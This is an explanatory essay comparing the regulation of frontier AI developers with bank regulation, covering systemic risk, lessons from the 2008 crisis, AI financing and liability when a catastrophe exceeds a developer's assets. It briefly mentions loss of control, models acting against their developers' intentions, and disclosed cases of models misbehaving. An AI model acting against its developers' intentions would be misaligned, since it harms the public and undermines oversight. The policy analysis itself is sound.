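# Bank Regulation as a Model for Catastrophic AI Risk

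## Why are AI developers compared with banks?

Governments regulate banks to limit the risks they take, because a failing bank hurts people who had no part in its decisions: depositors, firms that can no longer borrow, the workers at those firms, and taxpayers if the state steps in. Since about 2023, some researchers and central-bank economists, and at least one former bank trader, have applied the same reasoning to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They worry about an AI catastrophe, in which an AI system does very large harm to the public through accident, misuse or loss of control.

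Economists call a harm of this kind an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that its price does not include. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig give an example in the Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion*, an excerpt from their 2024 book on banking. A dye producer objects to a ban on dumping waste in a river because it would cost him $2 million, although it would be worth $20 million to everyone else. Without the ban, he keeps dumping because the $20 million loss falls on other people.

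### How a bank passes its losses on

A bank borrows money from depositors and investors and lends most of it out again. Its loans, securities and cash are its assets. The owners' share of the money behind those assets is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Capital is a source of funding that the bank has already used, so Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in the Bank of England primer *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn against the common phrase that banks "hold" capital, which suggests that it sits in a vault. Admati and Hellwig compare capital to the down payment on a house.

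Take two banks, each with assets of 100. One has capital of 3 and the other has capital of 10.

| | Capital of 3 | Capital of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed money | 97 | 90 |
| Leverage (assets divided by capital) | about 33 | 10 |
| Capital after a 4% fall in asset values | −1 | 6 |
| Owners' gain on their capital if asset values rise 4% | 133% | 40% |

After the fall, both banks have assets of 96. The thinly funded bank owes 97, so it is insolvent and its creditors are 1 short. The other bank has made a loss but is still solvent. A capital of 3 is realistic. According to Admati and Hellwig, some of the world's major financial institutions had equity of 2 or 3% of their total assets when the crisis began in 2007. A 2010 report to the German government, which one of them helped to write, called for at least 10%.

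The last row of the table shows why owners may still like thin capital, and limited liability makes it even more attractive. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they put into a company. Suppose each bank takes a gamble with even odds of adding 10 to its assets or removing 10, so the average gain is zero. The owners with 10 at stake gain or lose 10, so they have no reason to want the gamble. The owners with 3 at stake gain 10 or lose 3, while their creditors absorb the other 7. On average, those owners gain 3.5 and the creditors lose 3.5.

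Creditors who expected this would charge more interest or move their money elsewhere. But depositors with government insurance and investors who expect a rescue have little reason to check. This creates moral hazard, in which a bank takes more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation*, notes that an overly generous safety net can thus cause the instability it was meant to prevent. He still defends limited deposit insurance, arguing that it eases the political pressure to bail out whole banks.

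Regulators can respond with microprudential rules, which aim at the safety of each institution, and macroprudential rules, which aim at the stability of the whole system. *Macroprudential frameworks* (2014), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compares purely microprudential standards to a single speed limit for trucks and cars, whatever the traffic. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000), Andrew Crockett, then the head of the BIS, explained why such standards fall short. He observed that it is sensible for a single bank to lend more cautiously in a recession, but if every bank does so, the economy weakens further and the loans already on their books go bad. Crockett also thought that microprudential rules could attempt too much, since the occasional failure of one bank is not the problem.

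The distinction applies fairly well to AI. A safety test of one model is a microprudential measure. It gives little information about what happens when thousands of companies run their operations on that model.

### The comparison, step by step

The argument begins with private gain. A bank's owners keep the profit when a risky loan turns out well, and a frontier developer's investors keep the profit when a model sells. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes how large that profit may be. Training a leading model costs a great deal, serving another customer costs very little, and the possible market is the entire economy. Early entrants also have an advantage.

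The harm, however, may fall on outsiders. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, most of the people who lose power never subscribed to the model, and the subscription price did not include the risk to them. Vipra and Korinek liken such effects to environmental damage. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, describes the same problem in finance as a tragedy of the commons, in which no firm has enough incentive to limit its own risks to reduce the danger to other firms and third parties.

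Competition also discourages caution. A bank that turns down doubtful loans in a boom reports lower profits than its rivals. Crockett listed competitive pressure among the causes of excessive risk, along with impatient shareholders and the "fear of being left behind". Vipra and Korinek expect something similar in AI, where a developer may skimp on safety research to get ahead. The former trader Peter Chatwell argues that, without other rules, the AI labs have no choice but to continue the arms race. These are arguments from incentives, not measurements. Less competition would not necessarily solve the problem. Vipra and Korinek argue that if there were only a few developers, they might take more account of safety risks and would be easier to monitor, but monopoly profits could also pay for faster progress towards dangerous capabilities.

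The last reason for the comparison is that the public may bear much of the cost of a failure. Crockett cited International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that the direct costs of banking crises had exceeded 10% of GDP in more than a dozen cases within 15 years. After an AI catastrophe, the victims and the state would bear whatever the developer could not pay. But a government rescues a bank because keeping it open limits the damage, whereas keeping a developer in business would not help the victims of an engineered epidemic. Chatwell conceded a related objection, that AI labs do not provide finance to the economy as banks do, but replied that financial penalties are probably the only deterrent policymakers have.

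Chemical companies, like banks, seek private gain, can harm outsiders and face competitive pressure. These features support some kind of regulation, but the case for bank-style regulation requires something more particular to banks. The features usually cited are that banks tend to fail together and that governments feel obliged to rescue them.

### Three dangers that share a name

"Systemic risk from AI" can refer to quite different events. One is a financial crisis set off by AI used inside finance. For example, many funds might run trading agents built on the same few models, and the agents might all sell on the same afternoon. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how agents with overlapping training data could converge on similar strategies without colluding, and points out that existing macroprudential instruments focus on human failure.

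The bankruptcy of an AI company is a different event. Shareholders and lenders lose money, and businesses that depend on the company's models may lose service overnight, which Vipra and Korinek think could ruin them. The damage may be widespread, but it is economic and can occur without any fault in the models.

The third danger is an AI catastrophe, which could happen even if the developer is solvent and profitable. The case for treating developers as banks to reduce catastrophic risk depends on this danger, and the other two matter only where they affect it. A company close to bankruptcy may cut its safety staff, and a bankrupt one cannot compensate anyone. Financial regulators have also thought longer than regulators in other fields about many firms making the same mistake at once.

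### What "systemic risk" means in finance and in EU law

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines it as "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in single parts, and identifies three meanings in the literature. Some writers mean a shock so big that it hits nearly everyone. Others mean a chain reaction in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B defaults on Bank C. The chain stops at the first bank with enough capital to absorb its loss. A third group means that one bank fails and investors pull their money out of every bank with similar loans, before anyone has worked out which of them are sound. These banks have a common exposure, a dependence shared by many institutions, so one fault can hit them all at once even if they owe one another nothing.

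Contagion, the spread of failure from one institution to another, can happen by either of the last two routes, and the evidence that Kaufman and Scott collected favours common exposure. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest American bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The federal deposit insurer protected every creditor, so none of those banks lost anything. Congressional staff later calculated that, without that protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, and none would have if creditors had lost ten cents. Kaufman and Scott concluded that trouble at American banks had spread almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar exposures. They were writing five years before the crisis of 2008, so their conclusion covers only earlier failures.

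Schwarcz's longer definition covers markets as well as banks. It describes systemic risk as the risk that an economic shock triggers a chain of failures, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, and so makes capital more expensive or harder to get. The effect on capital matters because it places the damage in the wider economy. In 2009 the IMF, the BIS and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, also included the potential for serious consequences in the real economy as a requirement of their definition, which is quoted in *The Reduction of Systemic Risk in the United States Financial System*. Despite these definitions, *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* (2010) called the term "vague and amorphous" and doubted whether officials could use it to identify dangerous firms in advance.

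The European Union's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but its definition starts from what a single model can do, while the financial definitions start from what happens among many institutions. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, into the products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The European Commission can also designate a model on wider criteria.

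Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this leaves out what "systemic" means. They argue that decades of research on finance locate systemic risk in interactions rather than in the properties of single components. A modest model embedded deep in critical infrastructure may escape the Act, while a huge model that hardly anyone uses may fall under it. Several models with similar training data may all fail in the same way at the same moment, even if none is at the frontier. A model can also lose its "systemic" status when a better one appears, even if just as many people still rely on it. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to put duties only on the largest models, but they want the law to state such thresholds openly as a choice about whom to burden and to keep them out of the definition of the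 risk.

The criticism is sound on language and finance, but it is a weaker objection to the Act as a tool against catastrophe. A model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon is dangerous even without any interaction. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 focuses on risks of this type: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues' alternative is also very broad. It counts large-scale hallucination (the confident output of falsehoods) and the climate effects of computing as systemic risks, which also departs from the term's meaning in banking, though in a different way. A regulator would need to know both how dangerous one model is and how much else fails along with it, which are separate questions.

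### Who has drawn the comparison

The comparison dates from the first wave of policy writing after ChatGPT. In the summer of 2023, a month after seven American AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House, INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* recommended that the industry learn from finance. The article pointed out that both fields rely on opaque mathematical models that the executives in charge barely understand. It also described two differences. Financial regulators have data on past crises, but there were none for AI. Governments designed bank safety nets to allow 30 days for coordination, whereas a serious AI emergency might allow only one day.

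Vipra and Korinek discussed the idea in a few paragraphs that September. Large banks must have capital in proportion to their risks, so regulators might require developers to invest in safety research in proportion to theirs, and to publish basic facts about their models and precautions. The analogy is loose because capital is meant to absorb losses. Safety research may make a catastrophe less likely, but money already spent on it is not available to cover losses.

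Later proposals borrow other parts of the banking model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for rules that cover a developer's activities as a whole, including its protection against sabotage by insiders, which is close to how supervisors look at a bank. Peter Chatwell, in *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, proposed capital requirements that grow with the risk that a lab's models act against their developers' intentions. Writers for Lawfare drew on the securities industry instead and sketched a self-regulatory body for catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer would have to join it, and a government agency would oversee it. In August 2026 two Federal Reserve economists, writing in their own names, applied the mathematics of bank risk to large groups of AI agents that run on one shared model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, concluded that monitoring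 and after-the-fact detection cannot remove the risk created by sharing a model.

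## What failed in 2008, and does the AI industry share those weaknesses?

The 2008 financial crisis began with American mortgages. It became a worldwide panic because firms with very little capital had bought securities made from those mortgages, using money that lenders could withdraw overnight. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member body appointed by Congress to investigate the causes, concluded in January 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable.

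### From bad mortgages to a panic

A lender that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower stops paying. Securitisation moved much of that risk to investors. A bank bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them and sold securities backed by the borrowers' monthly payments. The lender got its money at once and could lend again, so its profit depended more on the number of loans than on their quality. At Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, high-risk loans rose from 19% of new lending in 2003 to 55% in 2006, according to *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011).

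Banks cut each pool of loans into slices called tranches. The bottom tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top tranche loses nothing until everything below it is gone. So even a pool of doubtful loans could have a top tranche rated triple-A, the grade for the safest debt. Banks also combined tranches from many pools and sliced them again into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs).

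The big investment banks held large amounts of this debt and had little capital to absorb a loss on it. According to the Commission's figures, quoted in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*, the five largest had, by one measure, up to $40 of assets for each dollar of capital in 2007. A fall of less than 3% in asset values could therefore wipe one of them out. The ratio was 75 to 1 at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages.

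Much of the borrowing was also very short-term. In the repo market, a firm hands over securities as collateral for a loan and often repays it the next day by borrowing again. At the end of 2007, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its owners' money and was borrowing between $50 billion and $70 billion overnight, four to six times as much. Its treasurer told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that until the week the firm was sold, he had never worried that repo lending might disappear. The lending disappeared in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns with more than $29 billion of government assistance, according to a transcript of the Commission's hearing (2010).

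The insurance company AIG had taken on the same mortgage risk by selling credit default swaps. The seller of a swap collects a fee and promises to compensate the buyer if a security defaults. Rooney (2011) reported in *Financial crisis was avoidable* that AIG sold $79 billion of this protection on mortgage securities. No rule required AIG to set money aside to cover these promises, and the Commission found that its senior managers did not know the terms of the contracts.

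Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. At the end of 2007 it had owned $111 billion of property and property securities, more than four times its capital, so a fall of a quarter in their value was enough to wipe out that capital. One of its creditors was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, which people treat much like a bank account. The fund held $785 million of Lehman debt and could no longer pay its investors a full dollar per share. Over the next two days, investors pulled a record sum out of money market funds, as Financial Planning's *Money Funds Lost $210 Billion, or 7% of Assets, Following Lehman Collapse* reports. On 19 September the government offered to insure the funds.

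The government had by then rescued Bear Stearns, taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, let Lehman fail and rescued AIG. The Commission thought this inconsistency added to the panic. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, officials rescued AIG because they feared its failure would harm the firms on the other side of its swaps and the market for short-term corporate borrowing.

### What it cost

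GAO's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013) surveyed estimates of how much more the economy would have produced without the crisis, which ranged from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion. American households lost nearly $11 trillion of wealth, and about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time the Commission reported.

The rescues themselves cost much less. Lucas (2019), in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts*, put the direct cost in the United States at about $500 billion, or 3.5% of GDP in 2009, and found that the largest gains went to the firms' unsecured creditors. This estimate counts the value of the risk that taxpayers took on, whether or not the money later came back. Similarly, a city that insures a factory against fire for free gives the owner something an insurer would have charged for, even if the factory never burns down. Officials sometimes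 give the impression that the rescues cost nothing. The US Treasury, for example, calculated that it and the Federal Reserve made $22.7 billion on the $182 billion they had committed to AIG, but that figure leaves out the value of the risk.

Even the low estimates of lost output are several times the cost of the rescues. Most of the externality fell on people who lost work, income or homes, and recovering all the bailout money does not compensate them.

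Four of the ten commissioners did not endorse the report. According to Rooney, three of them called it a list of things that went wrong that did not examine which ones caused the crisis, and they doubted that more regulation would have prevented a global problem. The first objection also applies to drawing lessons for AI, since a weakness present in 2008 did not necessarily cause the crisis. The evidence is firmer on credit ratings and supervision, because the Senate inquiry, led by a Democrat and a Republican, reached similar conclusions from internal company documents.

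### The parallel with AI

Lenny Mendonca, formerly of the consultancy McKinsey, and Martin Neil Baily, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, think the AI industry resembles finance before 2008 (Mendonca and Baily 2026). They point to extreme market concentration, deep connections between the main companies, and infrastructure with single points of failure. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88% of the market for large language models sold to businesses. One company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips. It makes them in Taiwan, where an earthquake briefly disrupted production in April 2024.

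Besides concentration, five specific failures contributed to the 2008 crisis, and they are a better test of the parallel with AI. Some have a close counterpart in the AI industry, some a partial one, and some none.

### Risk models fitted to calm years

Banks and rating agencies relied on mathematical models to judge mortgage securities, and the Commission found that the models too often replaced judgment. An invented example shows how data from good years can mislead. A pool holds 100 loans, a loan that defaults pays nothing, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default in a year. In calm years each loan has a 4% chance of default, for reasons unrelated to the other loans, such as illness or divorce. Under a model fitted to those years, the chance of more than 20 defaults is less than one in a billion. But suppose house prices fall everywhere in one year out of 20,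 and each loan's chance of default rises to 24% in that year. The true chance of a loss on the top tranche in any given year is then about one in 25. Banks' own stress tests before 2008 were misleading for much the same reason.

AI developers have no past catastrophes from which to estimate risk, so they rely on test results and a record of ordinary use, which can mislead in a similar way. If an AI model has handled a million requests without a dangerous failure, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about three in a million. At 100 million requests a day, that rate would still mean about 300 dangerous failures a day. The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but an attacker will look for requests that do not.

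A good record can create false confidence in both banking and AI, but before the 2008 crisis banks relied on precise risk estimates that were wrong. No estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe deserves the trust that banks placed in theirs, so AI developers are less likely to be misled by one.

### Evaluators paid by the firms they grade

The bank that created a mortgage security chose the rating agency and paid for the rating. The fee could reach $135,000 for an ordinary mortgage security and $750,000 for a CDO, and a strict agency risked losing the next one. Senate investigators found emails showing that agency staff knew their ratings would not hold and delayed tougher criteria to "preserve market share". Even after Moody's and Standard & Poor's improved their models, they often did not apply them to securities they had already rated.

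In 2006 Moody's gave its triple-A rating to more than 30 mortgage securities every working day, according to a statement in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Those ratings covered $869 billion of securities, and 83% of them were later downgraded. Senate investigators found that over 90% of the triple-A ratings given to mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 were eventually cut to junk, the grade for speculative debt. They considered the mass downgrades of July 2007 the most immediate cause of the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission instead named the collapse of house prices, but it agreed that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies.

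There is also some evidence that issuers shopped for the most lenient agency. Ichimura (2009), in *Benmelech and Dlugosz The Credit Rating Crisis*, summarises a study of CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans. Tranches rated by only one agency, especially Standard & Poor's, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe. We would expect this if issuers accepted the first good rating and sought no others, but it isn't proof, because those tranches may also have been worse in other ways.

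The conflict of interest has a close counterpart in AI. When a frontier developer commissions an outside safety test, it can choose and pay the evaluator and decide how much access to give and for how long. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften bad findings. Developers also run many of their own tests, so the evaluators work for the company they are evaluating. State-funded AI safety institutes reduce the problem because their income does not depend on the developer.

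However, a wrong credit rating could do wider damage than a wrong AI evaluation generally can. Some investors had to use credit ratings, and regulators tied capital requirements to them, so one wrong rating allowed many institutions to buy the same bad security. AI evaluations would come much closer to having that effect if a law required developers to pass an outside evaluation before release and let them choose the evaluator. Lawmakers could avoid this by having a public body assign the evaluators and paying for them through a levy on all developers.

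### Links that outsiders cannot see

Before the crisis, banks moved debt into separate companies whose borrowing did not appear in the banks' accounts. Citigroup's leverage at the end of 2007 was 32 to 1 on its books, but would have been 48 to 1 with those debts included. Credit default swaps added millions of contracts, each known only to its two parties, so when Lehman failed, lenders could not tell who else was in danger.

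AI financing has become more like this. *Is Your Pension Funding the AI Bubble?*, a post on the blog From the Prism, relays a Financial Times analysis from December 2025, which found that technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending off their balance sheets. They did this through special purpose vehicles, companies set up to own particular assets and owe the debt on them. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank estimated the potential exposure of the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres, at slightly over $4 trillion. That figure includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt.

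The Bank also described the financing as complex, circular and opaque, which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). In a circular deal, a chip manufacturer might invest in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the manufacturer's chips. The manufacturer reports higher sales and the developer reports new investment, but neither figure shows that anyone outside the deal wants the product.

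The AI industry therefore has a close counterpart to this weakness for financial losses, but only a partial one for an AI catastrophe. A guarantee can pass a loss from a data-centre owner to a bank, but it cannot pass on a model's ability to help an attacker. Anyone can also see the concentration that Mendonca and Baily describe, with many businesses using the same few models, though it is harder to find out which hospitals or power companies would stop working without one of them.

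### Supervisors who looked at one firm at a time

When two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns collapsed in June 2007, officials considered them "relatively unique", although many other funds held the same kind of securities. Days before Bear Stearns itself collapsed, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission said he was comfortable with the big investment banks' capital. A month before Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that securitisation had concentrated losses in a small number of very large institutions, although regulators had believed that it spread risk widely.

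AI oversight has a similar weakness, and in some respects a worse one. Safety testers mostly examine one model at a time, and Hacker and colleagues criticized the EU's AI Act for classifying models by their individual capabilities. Banking supervisors at least had accounts from every bank they oversaw and could in principle have combined them. No public body has comparable records of where frontier models are used and what depends on them.

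The exception is finance, where the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, set out a framework for monitoring how AI affects the financial system as a whole. It also warned that frontier models can find and exploit software flaws on a larger scale than before, which threatens many financial firms at once. However, the Bank's purpose is to protect financial stability, so its monitoring would largely not cover an AI catastrophe that left banks unharmed.

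### Warnings that nobody had to act on

The risks of subprime lending were known before the crisis. Washington Mutual's executives said in 2005 that the housing market "signifies a bubble". The bank's main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, recorded nearly 500 serious deficiencies there between 2003 and 2008 but did not consider enforcement action until the bank was losing large sums. The bank supplied 15% of the regulator's budget, and the regulator's director called it a "constituent". The Commission's main example is the Federal Reserve, which had the power to set mortgage lending standards nationwide but did not use it.

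Developers and researchers have given many warnings about AI, and some developers have disclosed cases of their own models misbehaving. A disclosure may lead to a fix, but in most places it does not oblige the company to withdraw the model or let an outside investigator in. Even a legal duty to report an incident is weaker than a duty to act on it. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models, and in July the Bank again pressed financial firms to act on it. Those firms can patch their own software faster, but they cannot change the models.

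The parallel with AI is also close, but American bank regulators before 2008 often had enough power and chose not to use it, while AI regulators in many countries would first have to get that power. The banking record suggests that they would then also need deadlines or triggers that limit their discretion. Relying on developers to police themselves would repeat an assumption that the Commission blamed for the crisis.

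### What Mendonca and Baily propose

Mendonca and Baily accept that no tool from bank regulation transfers directly to AI, but they suggest three adaptations. First, regulators would identify the AI providers, cloud platforms and chip manufacturers that the financial system depends on. Second, those companies would have to show that they have spare capacity and that customers could switch to another supplier, and financial firms would face limits on how much they rely on a single provider. Third, regulators would test whether financial firms could survive events such as the failure of a large cloud provider or a break in the supply of chips.

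These measures address the loss of a service. A second AI supplier lets a hospital keep working if the first goes offline, but it doesn't help if the first company's model has given someone the means to make a weapon. The proposal therefore covers financial and economic dangers much better than it covers an AI catastrophe. Mendonca and Baily, whose greatest concern about AI is the loss of jobs, do not present it as a solution to catastrophe.

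They are also rather confident about the banking rules they take as their model. They say the central reform, which made important banks carry more equity and long-term debt to absorb losses, has proved effective, and they point to the sharp fall in American bank failures afterwards. Failures would probably have fallen anyway once the weakest banks had gone. INSEAD Knowledge drew attention to the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which endangered the wider system although both were too small for the strictest supervision.

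### Could AI financing suffer a run?

One objection to the comparison with banks is that AI developers lack the short-term debt that turned mortgage losses into a panic. Bear Stearns's overnight lenders could refuse to renew their loans the next morning, and each had a strong reason to do so before the others did. An AI developer's shareholders can sell their shares but cannot demand their money back from the company, and the holders of a ten-year bond have to wait ten years for repayment. If the developer's prospects worsen, its shares and bonds lose value, but it does not have to find billions of dollars by the next day.

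The 2026 figures mostly support this reply for the technology companies, although they are borrowing far more than before. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Bonds can cause serious trouble when they fall due and the borrower has to borrow again, but the borrower usually has months or years of notice.

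The reply is weaker for the funds that invest in those companies or lend to them. Hedge funds have borrowed much more to buy shares, and AI-related companies account for part of the rise in share prices. If prices fall, the banks that lend to these funds can demand more collateral, which forces the funds to sell and pushes prices down further. AI companies are also borrowing from private credit funds, which make loans in place of banks. Some private credit funds for ordinary savers allow withdrawals even though their loans are hard to sell. The Bank noted in its July report that several had received many withdrawal requests and some had begun to limit withdrawals. A limit slows a run but may alarm investors in other funds. The Bank was describing private credit in general, and AI loans are only part of it.

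Guarantees and backup credit lines also deserve attention because, like AIG's swaps, they cost the guarantor little until something goes wrong. The largest hyperscalers have big incomes from other businesses that they can use to honour their promises, but many of those promises could fall due at once if demand for AI fell short of expectations.

AI developers and hyperscalers therefore rely little on run-prone funding, though some of their financiers do. This makes a repeat of 2008 less likely, but markets could still fall severely. It also gives little reassurance about an AI catastrophe, which could happen without anyone withdrawing money, since a cyberattack can spread through copied software and a pathogen can spread from person to person.

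Governments also know how to stop a run, by guaranteeing the debt or lending against good collateral, as they did in 2008. Chatham House, a British policy institute, attributes the success of that response partly to existing institutions and a shared understanding of how financial contagion works. But the Commission found that officials had no comprehensive plan and did not know how the firms were connected. Both can be right, because a central bank may understand runs in general without knowing which firm will be next. For AI, Chatham House recommends building up safety institutes, networks of technical experts and agreed emergency procedures before a crisis.

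## Who bears the loss when an AI catastrophe costs more than its developer owns?

The victims bear most of the loss, along with any government that compensates them. A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it causes, but victims cannot collect more than the company has. A company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that being judgment-proof also weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that costs others $100,000 than one that costs others $30,000, because either would take everything. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on making it safe.

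The shareholders of a thinly capitalised bank, much like those of an AI developer, keep the gains and lose at most their stake. But unlike the bank's creditors, who chose to lend to it, the victims of an engineered epidemic did not agree to take on the risk.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The developer is worth $50 billion. A precaution costing $3 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5%.

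| $ billion | Society | The developer's owners |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | 1,000 | 50 |
| Average yearly loss without the precaution | 10 | 0.5 |
| Average yearly loss with the precaution | 5 | 0.25 |
| Yearly benefit of the precaution | 5 | 0.25 |
| Benefit minus the $3 billion cost | +2 | −2.75 |

The precaution is a good investment for society, but the developer declines it. The precaution benefits the owners by half a percent of what they stand to lose, so they would take it only if they had more than $600 billion at stake.

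This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts counted the $3 billion precaution as reasonable care, a developer that took it would escape liability altogether. The precaution would then save the developer 1% of its stake, so a stake of $300 billion would be enough to justify it. Shavell proved that, in general, a negligence rule produces proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does. But the court has to know what proper care is. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that anyone knows this for AI, because a developer could follow every established practice and still release a dangerous model.

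A negligence rule also does little to influence whether a company runs a risky business at all. If the model in the example brought total benefits of $6 billion a year, it would not be worth running even with the precaution, which costs $3 billion and still leaves $5 billion of expected harm. The developer would run it anyway if its profit exceeded the $0.5 billion it expects to lose.

However, the possibility of bankruptcy also gives a company some reason to spend more on safety. It gets its precautions at a discount, because victims could not later collect the money it spent on them. The discount is tiny when disasters are rare. In the example it is 0.5% of $3 billion, or $15 million.

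### Why customers and investors do not close the gap

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competition does much more to prevent accidents that harm a product's users than accidents that harm third parties. A developer that stops its chatbot from making things up will win customers. But a firm that uses a model to write software still gets what it paid for if someone else uses the same model to attack a hospital. The firm therefore has little reason to investigate the developer's safeguards, just as an insured depositor has little reason to investigate a bank's loans.

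Investors have more to lose, but their possible loss is the $50 billion already in the example. A shareholder with $1 billion in the company loses $1 billion whether the harm is $50 billion or $1,000 billion. Pension funds that own shares across the economy are a partial exception, since a catastrophe would also damage their other holdings. But they usually own only a small part of each company and are poorly placed to judge its safety work.

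Better disclosure to investors does not make a developer bear losses greater than what it owns. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The company also warned that losses could exceed what insurers have the capacity or expertise to cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. An investor who believed the warnings could still buy the shares, because the price has to reflect only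 what the company would lose.

### Are frontier developers judgment-proof?

In December 2025, Trout tested whether each developer could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Trout chose that figure because it is roughly the most that any company can insure commercially, even by combining several large policies. Trout has an interest in the answer as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup in the AI insurance market, but finished the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

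| Developer | Finances in Trout's paper, mostly from the first half of 2025 | Could $20 billion bankrupt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets and revenue each in the hundreds of billions | Extremely unlikely |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion, with Elon Musk's fortune behind it | Less likely than for other startups |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, lost about $5 billion in 2024 | Unclear; depends on investors' reaction |
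| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion, revenue of about $2 billion a year | Plausible, unless it could raise more |
| Mistral, Cohere | Revenue of about $30 million and $100 million a year | Likely |

Some of these figures are already far out of date. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), enough to pay $20 billion six times over. xAI has become part of SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, and Michael Parekh expects OpenAI to follow in 2027, according to his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). A stock-market listing makes it easier to raise money in an emergency, but a parent company does not automatically owe its subsidiary's debts. A rich group could therefore keep its AI business in a subsidiary that owns very little. To address such arrangements, Shavell proposed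 extending liability to the parties that control the company at fault.

The $20 billion test shows how much difference ordinary insurance could make, not whether a developer could pay for a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and one estimate puts the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion would just about cover the hurricane but not the pandemic. If the developer in the worked example had $131 billion instead of $50 billion, the $3 billion precaution would still save its owners only about $0.7 billion a year.

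Victims might not receive all of the $131 billion either, because they might have to share it with Anthropic's computing suppliers. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Suppose it went bankrupt owing victims $1 trillion, and suppliers could claim half of what it had promised them, or about $400 billion. If the money were divided in proportion to claims, victims would receive about $94 billion.

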